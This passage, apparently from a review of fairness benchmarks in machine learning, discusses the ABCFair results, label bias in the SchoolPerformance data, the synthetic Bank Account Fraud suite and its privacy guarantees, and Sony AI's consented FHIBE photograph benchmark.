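| Prevalence sampling | – | – | – | – |
| Fairret, KL projection | 0.811 | 0.812 | – | – |
| Fairret, norm | 0.812 | 0.793 | – | – |
| Prejudice Remover | 0.812 | 0.792 | – | – |
| LAFTR | 0.654 | 0.688 | – | – |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.705 | 0.663 | 49.6% | 72.3% |
| Error Parity | 0.695 | 0.680 | 78.8% | 78.3% |

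The AUC columns are for scores and the accuracy columns are for decisions. Fairret's KL projection, an in-training penalty, was the best method for scores across intersections but never met either limit for decisions. Error Parity, the post-processing method that Cruz and Hardt released, was the best for decisions but seems to lose about 12 points of AUC when evaluated on scores.

That loss comes mostly from Error Parity's yes-or-no output rather than from enforcing fairness. Yes-or-no decisions don't rank people who get the same answer, so their AUC is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. The ordinary model's scores had a violation of only 0.046 for two groups, so a limit of 0.05 required no adjustment, but Error Parity's AUC at that limit was still only 0.696.

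The attribute format also had a large effect. The same ordinary model had a violation of 0.046 for two groups, 0.17 for attributes in parallel and 0.48 for intersections. Some of the increase is unavoidable, because at least one intersection must be as far from the overall rate as the most extreme of the larger groups, and small groups also vary more by chance.

Defrance and colleagues conclude that pre-processing methods struggle to reach low fairness violations. But when methods were judged on their decisions, four of the five in-training methods failed at the same limits. The fifth, exponentiated gradient, met the strictest limit, but its accuracy was 49.6%, compared with 70.2% for always giving the more common answer.

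A dash may also mean that nobody tried the right setting. Defrance and colleagues list between 7 and 11 strengths for each method on this task in their *Supplementary material* (2024), and they added some of these by hand to fill gaps in the tables. They also invented both fairret methods, the only ones in the benchmark that both handle attributes in parallel and can target all seven statistics. The benchmark therefore covers everything their own methods can do, although those methods' results in the decision columns are unimpressive.

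The published violations for the ordinary model's decisions, 0.31 for intersections and 0.50 for attributes in parallel, need correcting because the intersectional figure can't be the smaller one. Swapping them doesn't fully solve the problem, because the intersectional figure would then be 0.50, while seven of the ten methods never got below 0.75 for intersections, even at their weakest settings.

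### When the labels are biased

Label bias is a systematic error in the recorded outcomes that affects one group more than another. It can make a better model look worse, as with the arrest records in COMPAS.

Take two groups of 100 people, each with 50 who are qualified. The labels record all 50 in Group 1 but only 30 of the 50 in Group 2. Compare three models:

| Model | Selected in Groups 1 and 2 | Demographic parity difference | Accuracy against the labels | True accuracy |
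|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the labels | 50 and 30 | 0.20 | 100% | 90% |
| Selects everyone who is qualified | 50 and 50 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| Copies the labels, then adds 20 unqualified people from Group 2 | 50 and 50 | 0 | 90% | 80% |

The model that is right about everyone makes 20 mistakes in 200 when scored against the labels, so fairness appears to lower accuracy by ten points when it actually raises it by ten. Someone who has only the labels also can't tell this model from the one that closes the gap by selecting the wrong people.

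### Two sets of labels for the same students

Telling such models apart requires a fair label and a biased label for each person. Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders introduced a dataset with both, which ABCFair calls SchoolPerformance, in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023). They started with existing records from two Portuguese high schools, which include whether each student passed an exam. In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (2022), they treat the exam result as the fair label because every student had a chance to show what they could do, unlike a job applicant who isn't hired.

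The biased labels come from 107 participants. Each saw profiles of four boys and four girls, with details such as study time, absences and alcohol consumption, then ranked the eight students and predicted their grades (Lenders, 2024, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*). To strengthen any bias, Lenders first showed some participants material suggesting that boys do worse at school.

One way to turn these guesses into labels is to count a predicted grade of at least 10 out of 20 as a pass. The other is to label each participant's two lowest-ranked students as fails and the two highest-ranked as passes.

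| Label | Girls who pass | Boys who pass | Passing girls marked as failing | Passing boys marked as failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam result | 84% | 81% | – | – |
| Predicted grade | 88% | 73% | 12% | 23% |
| Ranking | 76% | 58% | 15% | 30% |

Lenders used the ranking version for experiments. In that version, the four students in the middle of each ranking keep their exam results, so half of the "biased" labels are correct by construction. Defrance and colleagues don't say which version they used.

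The dataset is better documented than most. The participants signed a consent form, a university ethics committee approved the study, and the licence allows anyone to share and adapt the data with attribution and on the same terms. There is less documentation about the students, some of whom were 15 when they reported how much they drank. Lenders' datasheet refers readers to an earlier paper for how the schools collected this information. In the NeurIPS checklist, Defrance and colleagues answered "NA" to the question on consent and referred readers to the original sources.

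### What ABCFair found on both sets

Defrance and colleagues trained models on the biased labels and measured accuracy against both those labels and the exam results. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels, as usual, but accuracy on the exam results rose as the demographic parity violation fell. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the exam results.

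This fits the worked example, but it could have another explanation. Of the 856 students, 707 passed the exam, so a rule that passes everyone is 82.6% accurate and has no demographic parity violation. The accuracies that Defrance and colleagues plot against the exam results lie roughly between 74% and 82%. A fairness-aware method could therefore have become both fairer and more accurate by passing more students, without getting better at recognising who deserved to pass. Balanced accuracy would help show which explanation is right, because a rule that passes everyone scores only 50% on it.

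The dataset is also small. If a fifth of the students are in the test set, accuracy on a single split has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and averaging over five splits of the same students only partly reduces it.

Lenders tested four other methods, with less encouraging results. Two of them, exponentiated gradient and massaging (which changes selected training labels), looked effective when evaluated on the biased labels. Against the exam results, they brought the pass rates of boys and girls closer together but often passed the wrong students, like the third model in the example. Lenders calls this "window dressing". The thesis is inconsistent about whether these methods were less accurate than no intervention. ABCFair's plots include none of the four methods, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that equalising pass rates can help or hurt,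 depending on which students pass.

### Newer paired and corrected labels

The strongest objection to SchoolPerformance is that its bias is partly artificial. Online participants, some of them primed with stereotypes, do not represent teachers or employers well. The exam results may not be entirely fair either, because some families can afford private lessons.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) later used the same data and also found that existing methods looked better than they were when judged on the biased student labels. It proposes a method that builds in an estimate of how often the labels are wrong for each group. In the example, if the labels miss 40% of the qualified people in Group 2, the recorded rate of 30% implies a true rate of 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%. Adriaensen and colleagues estimate these error rates from people who have both a biased and a fair label, and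 in simulations small errors in the estimates did little harm. Their method did best on the exam results, but the comparison wasn't equal, since the competing methods received no information about the fair labels.

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) studies a more realistic case, hiring. It uses an experiment in which economists sent 40,208 invented résumés to real employers and varied the applicants' ages. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the older ones. Because the résumés were otherwise comparable, the difference measures discrimination. Sariola and colleagues estimated how much age had affected each application, then changed the labels most likely to be wrong until both groups had the same callback rate. Methods that seemed fair on the original labels had a disparity of about ten percentage points on the corrected ones.

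The experiment gives good evidence of how much discrimination there was overall, but not of which applications it affected. Identifying those depends on a statistical model. Sariola and colleagues also report that training on corrected labels reduced disparities by up to 60% compared with the usual methods. Some of this advantage may come from correcting the training and test labels in the same way.

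Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, take real datasets with little discrimination and add a known bias to the training data only. For label bias, they subtract a penalty plus some random noise from one group's scores before applying the pass mark. With grades from 0 to 20 and a bias intensity of 0.2, the penalty is two points, so a student with 11 drops to 9 and fails. The approach can supply paired labels for larger datasets, but a uniform penalty is simpler than real prejudice, which Lenders found depends on other characteristics as well as sex.

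Legast and colleagues found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the unbiased test data, and found that a method's success depended on the type of bias. There was no trade-off partly because they chose datasets in which the groups already had similar outcomes. Where outcomes differ between groups, as they did for the lender, removing the difference from the predictions would reduce accuracy even if the labels were perfect.

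### Working without a second set

Most datasets will never have paired labels, and ordinary testing can't reveal label bias when the training and test data share it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) shows how much damage this bias can do. It relabelled some of a disadvantaged group's positive training examples as negative. When a fifth of those positive examples were relabelled, leaving the group out of the training data was better for fairness than including it.

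Researchers can sometimes collect better labels for a small sample and use it to estimate the error rates, as Adriaensen and colleagues do. When they can't, they can vary the assumed amount of bias, as with COMPAS. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) develops a general framework for this kind of sensitivity analysis, which covers biased labels.

The two-group example is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose researchers have only the recorded labels and want to compare the model that copies them with one that selects 20 more people from Group 2. If m of those 20 are really qualified and the other labels are correct, the accuracies are:

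```
copying the labels:      (200 − m) / 200
selecting 20 more:       (180 + m) / 200
```

The two are equal when m = 10. The researchers only need to know whether more than half of the 20 extra people were qualified, not exactly whom the labels missed.

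## Bank Account Fraud: publishing synthetic records in place of real ones

Many of the most relevant datasets are private. A bank that screens applicants with a model has large, recent records of decisions that matter, but it can't publish its customers' details. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) trained a generative model on a real bank's records, used it to produce artificial records with similar patterns, and released these as the Bank Account Fraud suite. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software.

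### From a bank's applications to a million synthetic records

The source data cover eight months of online account applications to a large consumer bank. A fraudster applies under a stolen or invented identity, then uses up the credit that comes with the account. About 1% of the applications were fraudulent. The model's task is to flag these applications, and the bank refuses an account to anyone flagged.

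Jesus and colleagues produced the synthetic records in five steps:

1. They trained 200 boosted-tree models, took the 43 columns that mattered most to the best five, and cut these to 30 by hand. Fewer columns make a generator easier to train and leave less information for tracing a person.
2. They added random noise to the values and grouped ages and incomes into bands.
3. They trained 70 versions of CTGAN, a generator for tables. It consists of two neural networks, one that produces records and one that tries to tell them from the training records. A column for the month lets the data change over time.
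4. They generated 2.5 million records and kept a million, chosen so that the number of applications and the fraud rate in each month matched the bank's. Twenty of the 70 generators could not produce a matching sample.
5. They removed any record identical to a real one, and kept the generator itself private.

### What the noise guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what an organisation releases. If a bank's procedure is differentially private, changing one customer's record hardly changes the probability of any possible release, so the release reveals little about that customer. Formally, for any two datasets that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results:

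```
P(result from one dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result from the other)
```

The number ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. With ε = 0.05, the probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.05. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000.

Jesus and colleagues write that their noise provides "some degree of differential privacy", but they don't state a value for the privacy budget, ε. They describe it as the inverse of the noise scale, which they set to 0.0001, so ε would be 10,000. The actual value depends on how they scaled the columns, which they don't explain, but a budget anywhere near 10,000 guarantees almost no privacy.

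The last step, removing exact matches with real records, isn't covered by a formal guarantee either. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) explain in *Where to Intervene?* that anyone can process a differentially private release further without weakening its privacy guarantee, provided they don't go back to the original data. Finding exact matches requires that data, and removing them still leaves in any record that differs from a real one in a single column.

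Jesus and colleagues acknowledge that re-identification remains possible. They rejected generators with built-in differential privacy because the resulting data were not useful enough. But the practical risk is probably low, because most columns are aggregates, such as the number of applications from a postcode, and the bank's data had already been anonymised.

### How close the copies are

To check the synthetic records, the team trained and tested boosted trees on different combinations of real and synthetic data. They measured the share of fraud that a model catches when it wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants:

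| Training data | Test data | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 75.4% |
| Synthetic | Real | 62.7% |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 56.0% |
| Real | Synthetic | 37.2% |

The second row is encouraging because a model trained only on synthetic records caught about as much real fraud as the best logistic regression trained on real ones (62.9%). The last row is worse, because a model trained on real records missed most of the synthetic fraud. The privacy steps explain only a small part of this, since what appears to be the same generator without them scored 44.2% in that row.

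The synthetic data also weaken the strongest correlations with fraud. The top two were 0.090 and 0.089 in the bank's data, but the same columns had correlations of 0.050 and 0.037 in the synthetic data. Jesus and colleagues report that only one column's correlation changed sign, although their figures show that two did, both of them close to zero.

They chose the generator with the best result in the third row because users will train and test on synthetic data. This rule is reasonable, but it favors generators that make fraud easy to find, even if that fraud doesn't resemble the fraud in the bank's real data. One of the rejected generators scored higher in the second row, at 65.3%.

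### Six datasets with different biases

The suite has a base dataset and five variants, each with a million records from the same generator. The sensitive attribute is age, divided at 50:

| Dataset | Share over 50 | Fraud rate, 50 and under | Fraud rate, over 50 | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23% | 0.9% | 1.8% | – |
| Variant I | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Fewer older applicants |
| Variant II | 50% | 0.4% | 1.9% | Larger gap in fraud rates |
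| Variant III | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Fraud easier to detect among younger applicants |
| Variant IV | 50% | 0.3%, then 1.5% | 1.7%, then 1.5% | Gap in fraud rates disappears after six months |
| Variant V | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | As Variant III, but only for six months |

For most variants, Jesus and colleagues kept different proportions of the generated records. For Variants III and V, they also added two columns of random numbers whose averages depend on age group and fraud. The early gap in Variant IV could represent a biased way of collecting the training data. Variant V imitates a common problem in fraud detection, where criminals change their behaviour and the old warning signs no longer predict fraud. The researchers know exactly what bias they added, but every variant also inherits any bias in the bank's own data, and nobody has measured that bias.

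### The bank's limit on false alarms

Accuracy is a misleading measure for this task. If 1,100 of 100,000 applications are fraudulent, a model that flags nobody is 98.9% accurate. A model that catches 56% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants is only 94.6% accurate, though it would be more useful to a bank.

The suite therefore uses an industry rule. Researchers set the cut-off so that the false positive rate is 5%, then compare how much fraud each model catches. Banks limit this rate because wrongly flagged customers may go elsewhere, and *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (2023) notes that the losses can outweigh the gains from catching fraud.

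The fairness measure is the lower of the two age groups' false positive rates divided by the higher. A ratio of 1 means that honest applicants in both groups face the same risk of refusal. False positive rates are also a better choice than true positive rates, which are measured on fraudulent applications. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters impersonate older people because banks offer older people more credit. The age on a fraudulent application may therefore be the victim's, so a gap in true positive rates wouldn't show how the model treats older and younger applicants.

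### One hundred settings on each dataset

For baseline results, the team trained LightGBM, a popular version of boosted trees, on every dataset with each of 100 random hyperparameter settings. The search covered eight hyperparameters, including the number of trees (20 to 10,000) and their maximum depth. The team trained the models on the first six months of data and tested them on the last two.

On the base dataset, the models that caught the most fraud had a fairness ratio of about 0.3. Given the dataset's mix of ages, such a model refuses roughly 11% of honest applicants over 50 and 3% of other honest applicants. Many models were fairer on Variant I, where both age groups have the same fraud rate. Models were no less fair on Variant II than on the base dataset, which surprised the team because the gap in fraud rates is much larger in Variant II. Models caught less fraud on Variants IV and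 V than on II and III, since part of what they had learned no longer applied.

The settings that did best on the base dataset were not always the best on the other datasets. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the team ran each setting once, with a fixed seed. The test months probably contain a little over 2,000 frauds, so a detection rate near 50% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The team also had no separate validation data and recommends that other researchers set some aside.

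None of the 100 settings used a fairness-aware method, so the paper doesn't rank such methods. In *Aequitas Flow*, Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues (2024) later released a toolkit that combines the suite with 15 methods and an automatic hyperparameter search. *Fair for a few* (2025) and *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) use only the base dataset, without the variants whose known biases distinguish the suite.

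### Why noise can blur small groups

Many differentially private generators count how many people have each combination of characteristics, add noise to the counts, and produce records that fit the noisy counts. The noise has to hide whether any one person is in the data, so it is as large for a group of a hundred people as for a group of a million.

With ε = 0.1, the noise usually added to a single count has a standard deviation of about 14. An error of 14 in the number of people with high incomes changes their recorded share by 0.14 percentage points in a group of 10,000, but by 14 points in a group of 100. A benchmark built on those records could show a large gap between two groups where there was none, or hide a real one.

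In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the damage separately for each group. If training on synthetic instead of real records lowers a model's accuracy by two points for one group and ten for another, the disparate impact is eight points. They expect noise to favour majority groups in most cases, but warn that some generators have the opposite effect. Disparate impact can also arise without noise, because a generator may be too simple to represent the patterns in one group and because small samples are less reliable.

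Training a separate generator for each group can help with the first of these problems. Andrey and colleagues prove that this keeps the same privacy guarantee, but each generator then learns from fewer people, which may worsen the results for small groups.

### Would the same method win on real records?

A benchmark can lose some detail and still be useful if it ranks methods correctly. If every method catches 20% less fraud on synthetic records, the ranking stays the same. But a method that relies on the two weakened columns could lose more than the others and rank below them.

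Jesus and colleagues compared detection rates, distributions and correlations, but not rankings. Evidence from physics suggests that whether synthetic data preserve rankings depends on the generator. *Synthics* (2026) ranked model settings on artificial datasets designed to resemble physics data, then compared those rankings with the ranking on real data. The ranking from the specialised generator was close to the real one, the ranking from a simpler generator based on random trees matched it only partly, and the ranking from pure noise didn't match it at all. These rankings were of predictive performance. Fairness rankings are probably harder to preserve, because they were much less stable than performance rankings even between versions of Bank Marketing, which are all real data.

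Feedzai is well placed to check whether methods rank the same on the synthetic and real data. In *FairGBM*, Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022) compared several in-training methods on real account-opening fraud data, training 100 models for each method. Feedzai could run the same methods on the synthetic suite and publish both rankings without revealing anything about any customer.

### Fairness-aware methods on private synthetic data

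Angelozzi and Arcolezi ran the largest test so far of fairness-aware methods trained on differentially private synthetic tables. They generated synthetic training data from Adult, COMPAS, the Utah part of ACSIncome and an artificial dataset, each at 12 privacy levels from ε = 0.05 to ε = 20. They then tested eight methods with three types of base model and 20 seeds. Unlike users of the Bank Account Fraud suite, they tested the models on original records that the generator had never used. In three of the four datasets, those records describe real people.

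The main generator, AIM, repeatedly selects a few columns, measures how often their values occur together, and adds noise. Compared with ordinary models trained on the same synthetic data, the fairness-aware methods reduced the equal opportunity difference by 0.12 on average and the demographic parity difference by 0.09. Each of these measures improved in about three quarters of the comparisons, but the gap in accuracy between groups grew by 0.02.

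Post-processing gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. The two strongest methods were equalized odds post-processing and reject option classification, which changes decisions for people whose scores are close to the cut-off. Reweighting the training records reduced gaps in approval rates but lowered accuracy moderately. Learning fair representations nearly eliminated some gaps but lost far more accuracy, and on COMPAS it occasionally produced training data with only one outcome. Exponentiated gradient helped a little, and grid search hardly helped.

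Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned the post-processing methods on real records that the other methods never used and that the privacy guarantee didn't cover, a possible flaw in the comparison. To check, they tuned on synthetic records instead. Post-processing still came first, although the switch mattered more at the strictest privacy levels. They also tried 25 settings for each in-training method, with little effect.

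Their statistical tests are less convincing. To compare the three kinds of method, they combined accuracy and fairness into one score with equal weights, and different weights could change the ranking. On this score, the best post-processing method beat the best pre-processing method in 73% of comparisons and the best in-training method in 79%. The reported p-values are below 10⁻¹⁶, but the 11,088 comparisons all come from four datasets, and most runs are counted four times because the score has four versions. The results are strong evidence about those four datasets but much weaker evidence about other datasets.

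The ranking agrees with Cruz and Hardt's results on real data, but it may not extend to the Bank Account Fraud suite. With a second generator, MST, models were much less accurate than with real data, even when privacy was weak. Angelozzi and Arcolezi left out generators of CTGAN's type because earlier benchmarks had found that the private versions do worse on tabular data.

### When the builder chooses the bias

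The fourth dataset in that study came from BiasOnDemand, a program that needs no real records at all. Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, built it so that researchers could control exactly which biases a dataset contains. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) uses equations of this kind for an example about loans, in which one line sets each person's salary:

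```
salary = random amount − β × A
```

Here A is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. With β = 0 the groups have the same average salary, and with β = 5,000 the disadvantaged group earns 5,000 less on average. Other lines of the program calculate a score from the person's circumstances and turn it into a true outcome. The program can then distort what the researcher sees, for example by recording some of one group's successes as failures. It also keeps the true outcomes, so every record has both a fair and a biased label, as in the SchoolPerformance data.

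Baumann and colleagues found that post-processing could correct several types of bias, often without losing accuracy, but could not correct errors in the recorded outcome. They also found that leaving the sensitive attribute out of a model's inputs can make the model less fair. For example, if a test understates one group's ability by ten points, a model that has group membership as an input can add the points back.

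The "right answer" still depends on a moral judgement. Baumann and colleagues distinguish historical bias, where past injustice has really changed people's outcomes, from measurement bias, where the records are wrong. Adriaensen and colleagues point out that the two biases are mathematically equivalent for the outcome column in this program. The same file could describe people who failed to repay because of past discrimination, or people who repaid but whose payments the bank misrecorded. A lender would need to respond differently in each case, and the builder knows which case applies only because they chose it.

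Artificial data also can't show how common or how strong a bias is in real life. Angelozzi and Arcolezi adjusted the program's settings until the gaps between groups were large. Their models had only two inputs besides the group, each divided into five bins, so there were at most 25 kinds of applicant in each group. A method that fails on such a simple problem has a serious weakness, but one that succeeds may still fail on a bank's data, with its 30 columns. *Introducing a Family of Synthetic Datasets for Research on Bias* (Blanzeisky, 2021) presents a more complicated generator with 18 interacting columns, but the people who build such generators also have to invent the relationships between columns.

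### Access without outside checks

The Bank Account Fraud suite gives anyone access to a million records based on a decision that banks make, with a sensitive attribute and a realistic limit on errors. No other public dataset on account-opening fraud existed when the suite was released. It is a large gain for developing methods and finding their weak points, and it poses little risk to the bank's customers.

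Because the published records are synthetic, nobody outside Feedzai and the bank can trace an error to its source. If the bank had mislabelled some honest older applicants as fraudsters, the generator would have learned the error, and the synthetic file would contain no real cases to investigate. By contrast, Barenstein found the mistake in the COMPAS file by checking dates in the published records, and Ding and colleagues rebuilt Adult from the original census survey. Census microdata are easier to check because the published records are still real people's answers, even though the Census Bureau alters some values to protect confidentiality.

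Synthetic data don't settle the question of consent either. Applicants explicitly agreed to have their data stored and processed, but Jesus and colleagues don't say whether anyone told the applicants about a public benchmark. The builders of FHIBE asked people for permission to publish real photographs, which was more expensive.

An independent auditor with access to the bank's data could make some of the checks that the synthetic release prevents. The auditor could check a sample of the labels, calculate the actual privacy budget, and run a fixed set of fairness-aware methods on both the real and synthetic data. Until someone does this, the suite's rankings are good evidence of how methods compare on synthetic applicants, but it remains a hypothesis that the same rankings hold for real applicants.

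## FHIBE: a photograph benchmark built on consent

Testing whether a phone recognises every user's face requires photographs of real people, and most researchers have taken these from the web without asking the people in them. In November 2025 Sony AI, a research subsidiary of the Sony Group, released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) as an alternative. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and territories. The people signed consent forms and were paid.

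### Faces taken from the web

Fairness researchers still use photographs of faces collected from the web. The Fair Fairness Benchmark, for example, includes CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and UTKFace, which has more than 20,000 faces labeled with age, gender and ethnicity.

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FHIBE, compares it with 27 earlier datasets used to test fairness. Most of these came from the web, and only four have documentation that mentions consent. As criticism of scraping grew, the creators of seven well-known datasets withdrew them, usually without giving a reason. Copies of withdrawn datasets still circulate inside newer ones. A Creative Commons licence doesn't show that the person in a photograph agreed to anything, because it comes from the copyright owner, usually the photographer.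 Some dataset creators nevertheless thought that choosing photographs with these licences avoided the problem.

The labels in scraped collections are also a problem, because annotators usually have to guess a person's gender or race, and the categories can be crude. CelebAMask-HQ, which adds detailed outlines of facial features to photographs from CelebA, records skin only as "pale" or "not pale". Of the 2,824 photographs in its test set, 2,683 are "not pale". That group must include most of the white celebrities, so researchers can't use the label to compare white people with Black people.

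According to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*, the lack of good options has pushed some developers into "ethics nihilism", where they don't check for bias at all.

### Meta's Casual Conversations

Meta, the owner of Facebook, had already published two collections of videos made with the participants' consent. FHIBE has fewer people than either, but they come from many more places:

| | Casual Conversations v1 | Casual Conversations v2 | FHIBE |
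|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,011 | 5,567 | 1,981 |
| Videos or photographs | 45,186 | 26,467 | 10,318 |
| Places | Five US cities | Seven countries | 81 countries and territories |
| Share from Africa | 0% | 0% | 44.7% |
| Share from Europe | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Skin tone | Judged by annotators | Judged by annotators | Reported by the person |
| Outlines of bodies and faces | No | No | Yes |

Participants in Meta's second collection mostly sit indoors and face the camera, with only their heads and shoulders visible, so a developer can't use these videos to test whether a car detects a pedestrian who is bending down. Xiang and colleagues also object that Meta gives no details of how it obtained consent for the second collection.

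### Recruitment and the consent form

In *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain that Sony hired outside companies to find participants. It considered ten companies, gave six of them a small trial, and chose four after checking their security and privacy. Three of the four supplied the photographs, recruiting crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) who could each submit up to ten. Participants could submit old pictures if they came from a phone or digital camera released in 2011 or later.

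Participants had to be adults and could not live in mainland China, in countries under US sanctions, or in California, Illinois, Texas or Washington. Hutiri and Hoag don't explain why Sony left out the four states, but Illinois, Texas and Washington have laws on biometric data, and California has a broad privacy law.

The invitation had to state the pay and the purpose, and say that the photographs and personal details would become public. It also had to warn that someone might misuse the pictures, for example in deepfakes or to create a false identity online. In the consent form, people agreed to share images of their face and body and their biometric data, and to let their data be transferred to countries with weaker privacy laws. If two people appeared in a photograph, both had to sign. Sony told the companies not to offer bonuses for recruiting friends or to help people through the sign-up,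 so that nobody would feel pressured or rushed. An outside ethics board approved the plan.

All the documents were in English, so participants first took a language test. They had to answer two of three multiple-choice questions correctly and could try twice. One question asked for a word similar to "significant", with the options "unimportant", "important" and "trivial". If every question had three options, someone guessing at random would pass about 45% of the time. The test is therefore weak evidence that everyone understood a legal document about biometric data. Translating the form would also have been risky, since consent given on a mistranslated form may not be valid.

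### Twelve times the minimum wage

Sony required the companies to pay participants at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time a task took. Sony compared the rates the companies reported with international wage data. Half of the people in the photographs earned at least 12 times the minimum wage.

This is generous for crowd work, and people in scraped datasets get nothing. But the multiple measures pay for time spent, and submitting a few old photographs may take only minutes, while the pictures can stay public for up to 20 years. Xiang and colleagues don't say how much a typical participant received in total.

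### Pronouns, ancestry and skin tone

The people in the photographs described themselves. Sony asked for pronouns instead of gender, because pronouns are usually already public and gender identity can be dangerous to reveal in some places. It asked for ancestry by world region instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries. Participants also reported their age, nationality, hair, skin tone, pose and surroundings. Annotators added only what they could judge better from the image, such as body outlines and joint positions.

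Sony also collected height, weight, disability, pregnancy and country of residence, but publishes only overall statistics for these. So outside researchers can't use FHIBE to test whether a model fails more often on disabled people. Withholding the country of residence protects people less than it seems to, because the files include each person's nationality and the country where each photograph was taken.

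Some of FHIBE's self-reported labels are imprecise. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) compares the labels with those of Sony's own specialists, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For two of the companies, the scores were 0.94 and 0.96 for facial hairstyle, but only 0.53 and 0.48 for skin tone, which has six categories. A small difference between neighbouring skin tones in FHIBE therefore means little.

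### Removing bystanders

Some photographs showed strangers in the background who had not consented. Annotators marked these people, and an image generator painted over them, prompted to produce a picture with no people. Sony removed number plates, bank cards and similar details in the same way, and people then checked each result. About 10% of the images had something removed.

Xiang and colleagues painted over parts of the images instead of using the simpler method of blurring faces, because a tattoo or birthmark can still identify someone whose face is blurred. The painting could have made the images unrealistic, so they ran models for four tasks on the images before and after the change and found no significant difference in performance.

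### Photographs of somebody else

The three companies delivered 28,703 photographs. Sony rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for breaking the instructions. It rejected 5,855, about one in five of those delivered, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms, even though the companies had been hired partly for their ability to collect consent.

Some people had probably sent in pictures of strangers to earn the fee. Sony searched the web for matching images and looked for inconsistencies, such as a landmark that didn't fit the stated location. It removed 3,848 suspicious photographs from 1,718 people, which left 2,017 people. The team then searched more thoroughly for a random sample of 400 of them and found 14 online.

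Sony removed those 14 as well, but it did not search as thoroughly for the other 1,617. At the same rate of 3.5%, about 57 of them would have pictures online. Some of those people may have posted the pictures themselves, and other stolen pictures may come from private accounts that no search can find. So FHIBE may well include some people who never consented, though far fewer than a scraped dataset.

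Xiang and colleagues suggest that their ethical rules may have encouraged fraud. The companies paid more for photographs of people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit pictures of them. The suspicious photographs were more likely to show older people and people with lighter skin, so removing them made FHIBE less balanced.

### Withdrawal and permitted uses

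Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Sony verifies the person's identity and has committed to handling requests within 30 days. It then publishes a new version without the person's photographs and emails all registered users, who must delete the old version. Where possible, it substitutes a picture of someone with the same pronouns, age group and ancestry. Withdrawal can't undo research others have already published or software they have built.

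Anyone who registers and accepts the terms gets access immediately. Sony AI lets people use FHIBE only to measure and reduce bias, so companies may not train ordinary models on it. This protects the participants and keeps the test useful, since a model that had trained on the photographs would score too well. Users also may not try to identify anyone in the photographs or use them to evaluate tools for policing or emotion recognition.

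Another rule forbids inferring people's gender or race from the images. Taken literally, it would stop outside researchers from repeating one of Sony's own experiments, which checked how a model guesses gender. Sony presumably doesn't intend this, but an explicit exception for bias tests would help.

### What FHIBE revealed about existing models

Xiang and colleagues tested finished models on eight tasks and did not compare fairness-aware methods. These are results for two of the tasks on FHIBE and on older datasets from the web:

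| Task and model | Older dataset, women | Older dataset, men | FHIBE, she/her | FHIBE, he/him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face verification, FaceNet | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Face verification, ArcFace | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Face verification, CurricularFace | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Face detection, MTCNN | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Face detection, RetinaFace | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

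In face verification, a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. Its score is the share of genuine pairs it accepts when the cut-off is set to accept only 0.1% of pairs showing different people. On FHIBE, FaceNet accepted 82% of the genuine pairs for people who use "he" and 60% for people who use "she". On IMDB-WIKI, an older dataset of actors' photographs, all three models tested show almost no gap. Xiang and colleagues traced the gap in FHIBE to hairstyles, which varied more among the people who use "she". If they are right, a developer could make the model less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more photographs of women.

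The exact figures are less certain. The researchers used 3,000 pairs of strangers for each group, and 0.1% of 3,000 is three pairs, so a few lookalikes can move the cut-off and change the score. They also calculated each group's score separately, whereas a phone normally uses one cut-off for everybody. With a single cut-off, some of the gap could appear as strangers unlocking the phone instead of owners being locked out.

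In face detection, which only requires finding the faces in a picture, models scored higher on women than on men in both datasets, but the gap was smaller in FHIBE. For RetinaFace, one cause was baldness, which makes a face harder to find and was more common among the men. FHIBE's detailed labels support this kind of explanation, which gender and age labels alone could not.

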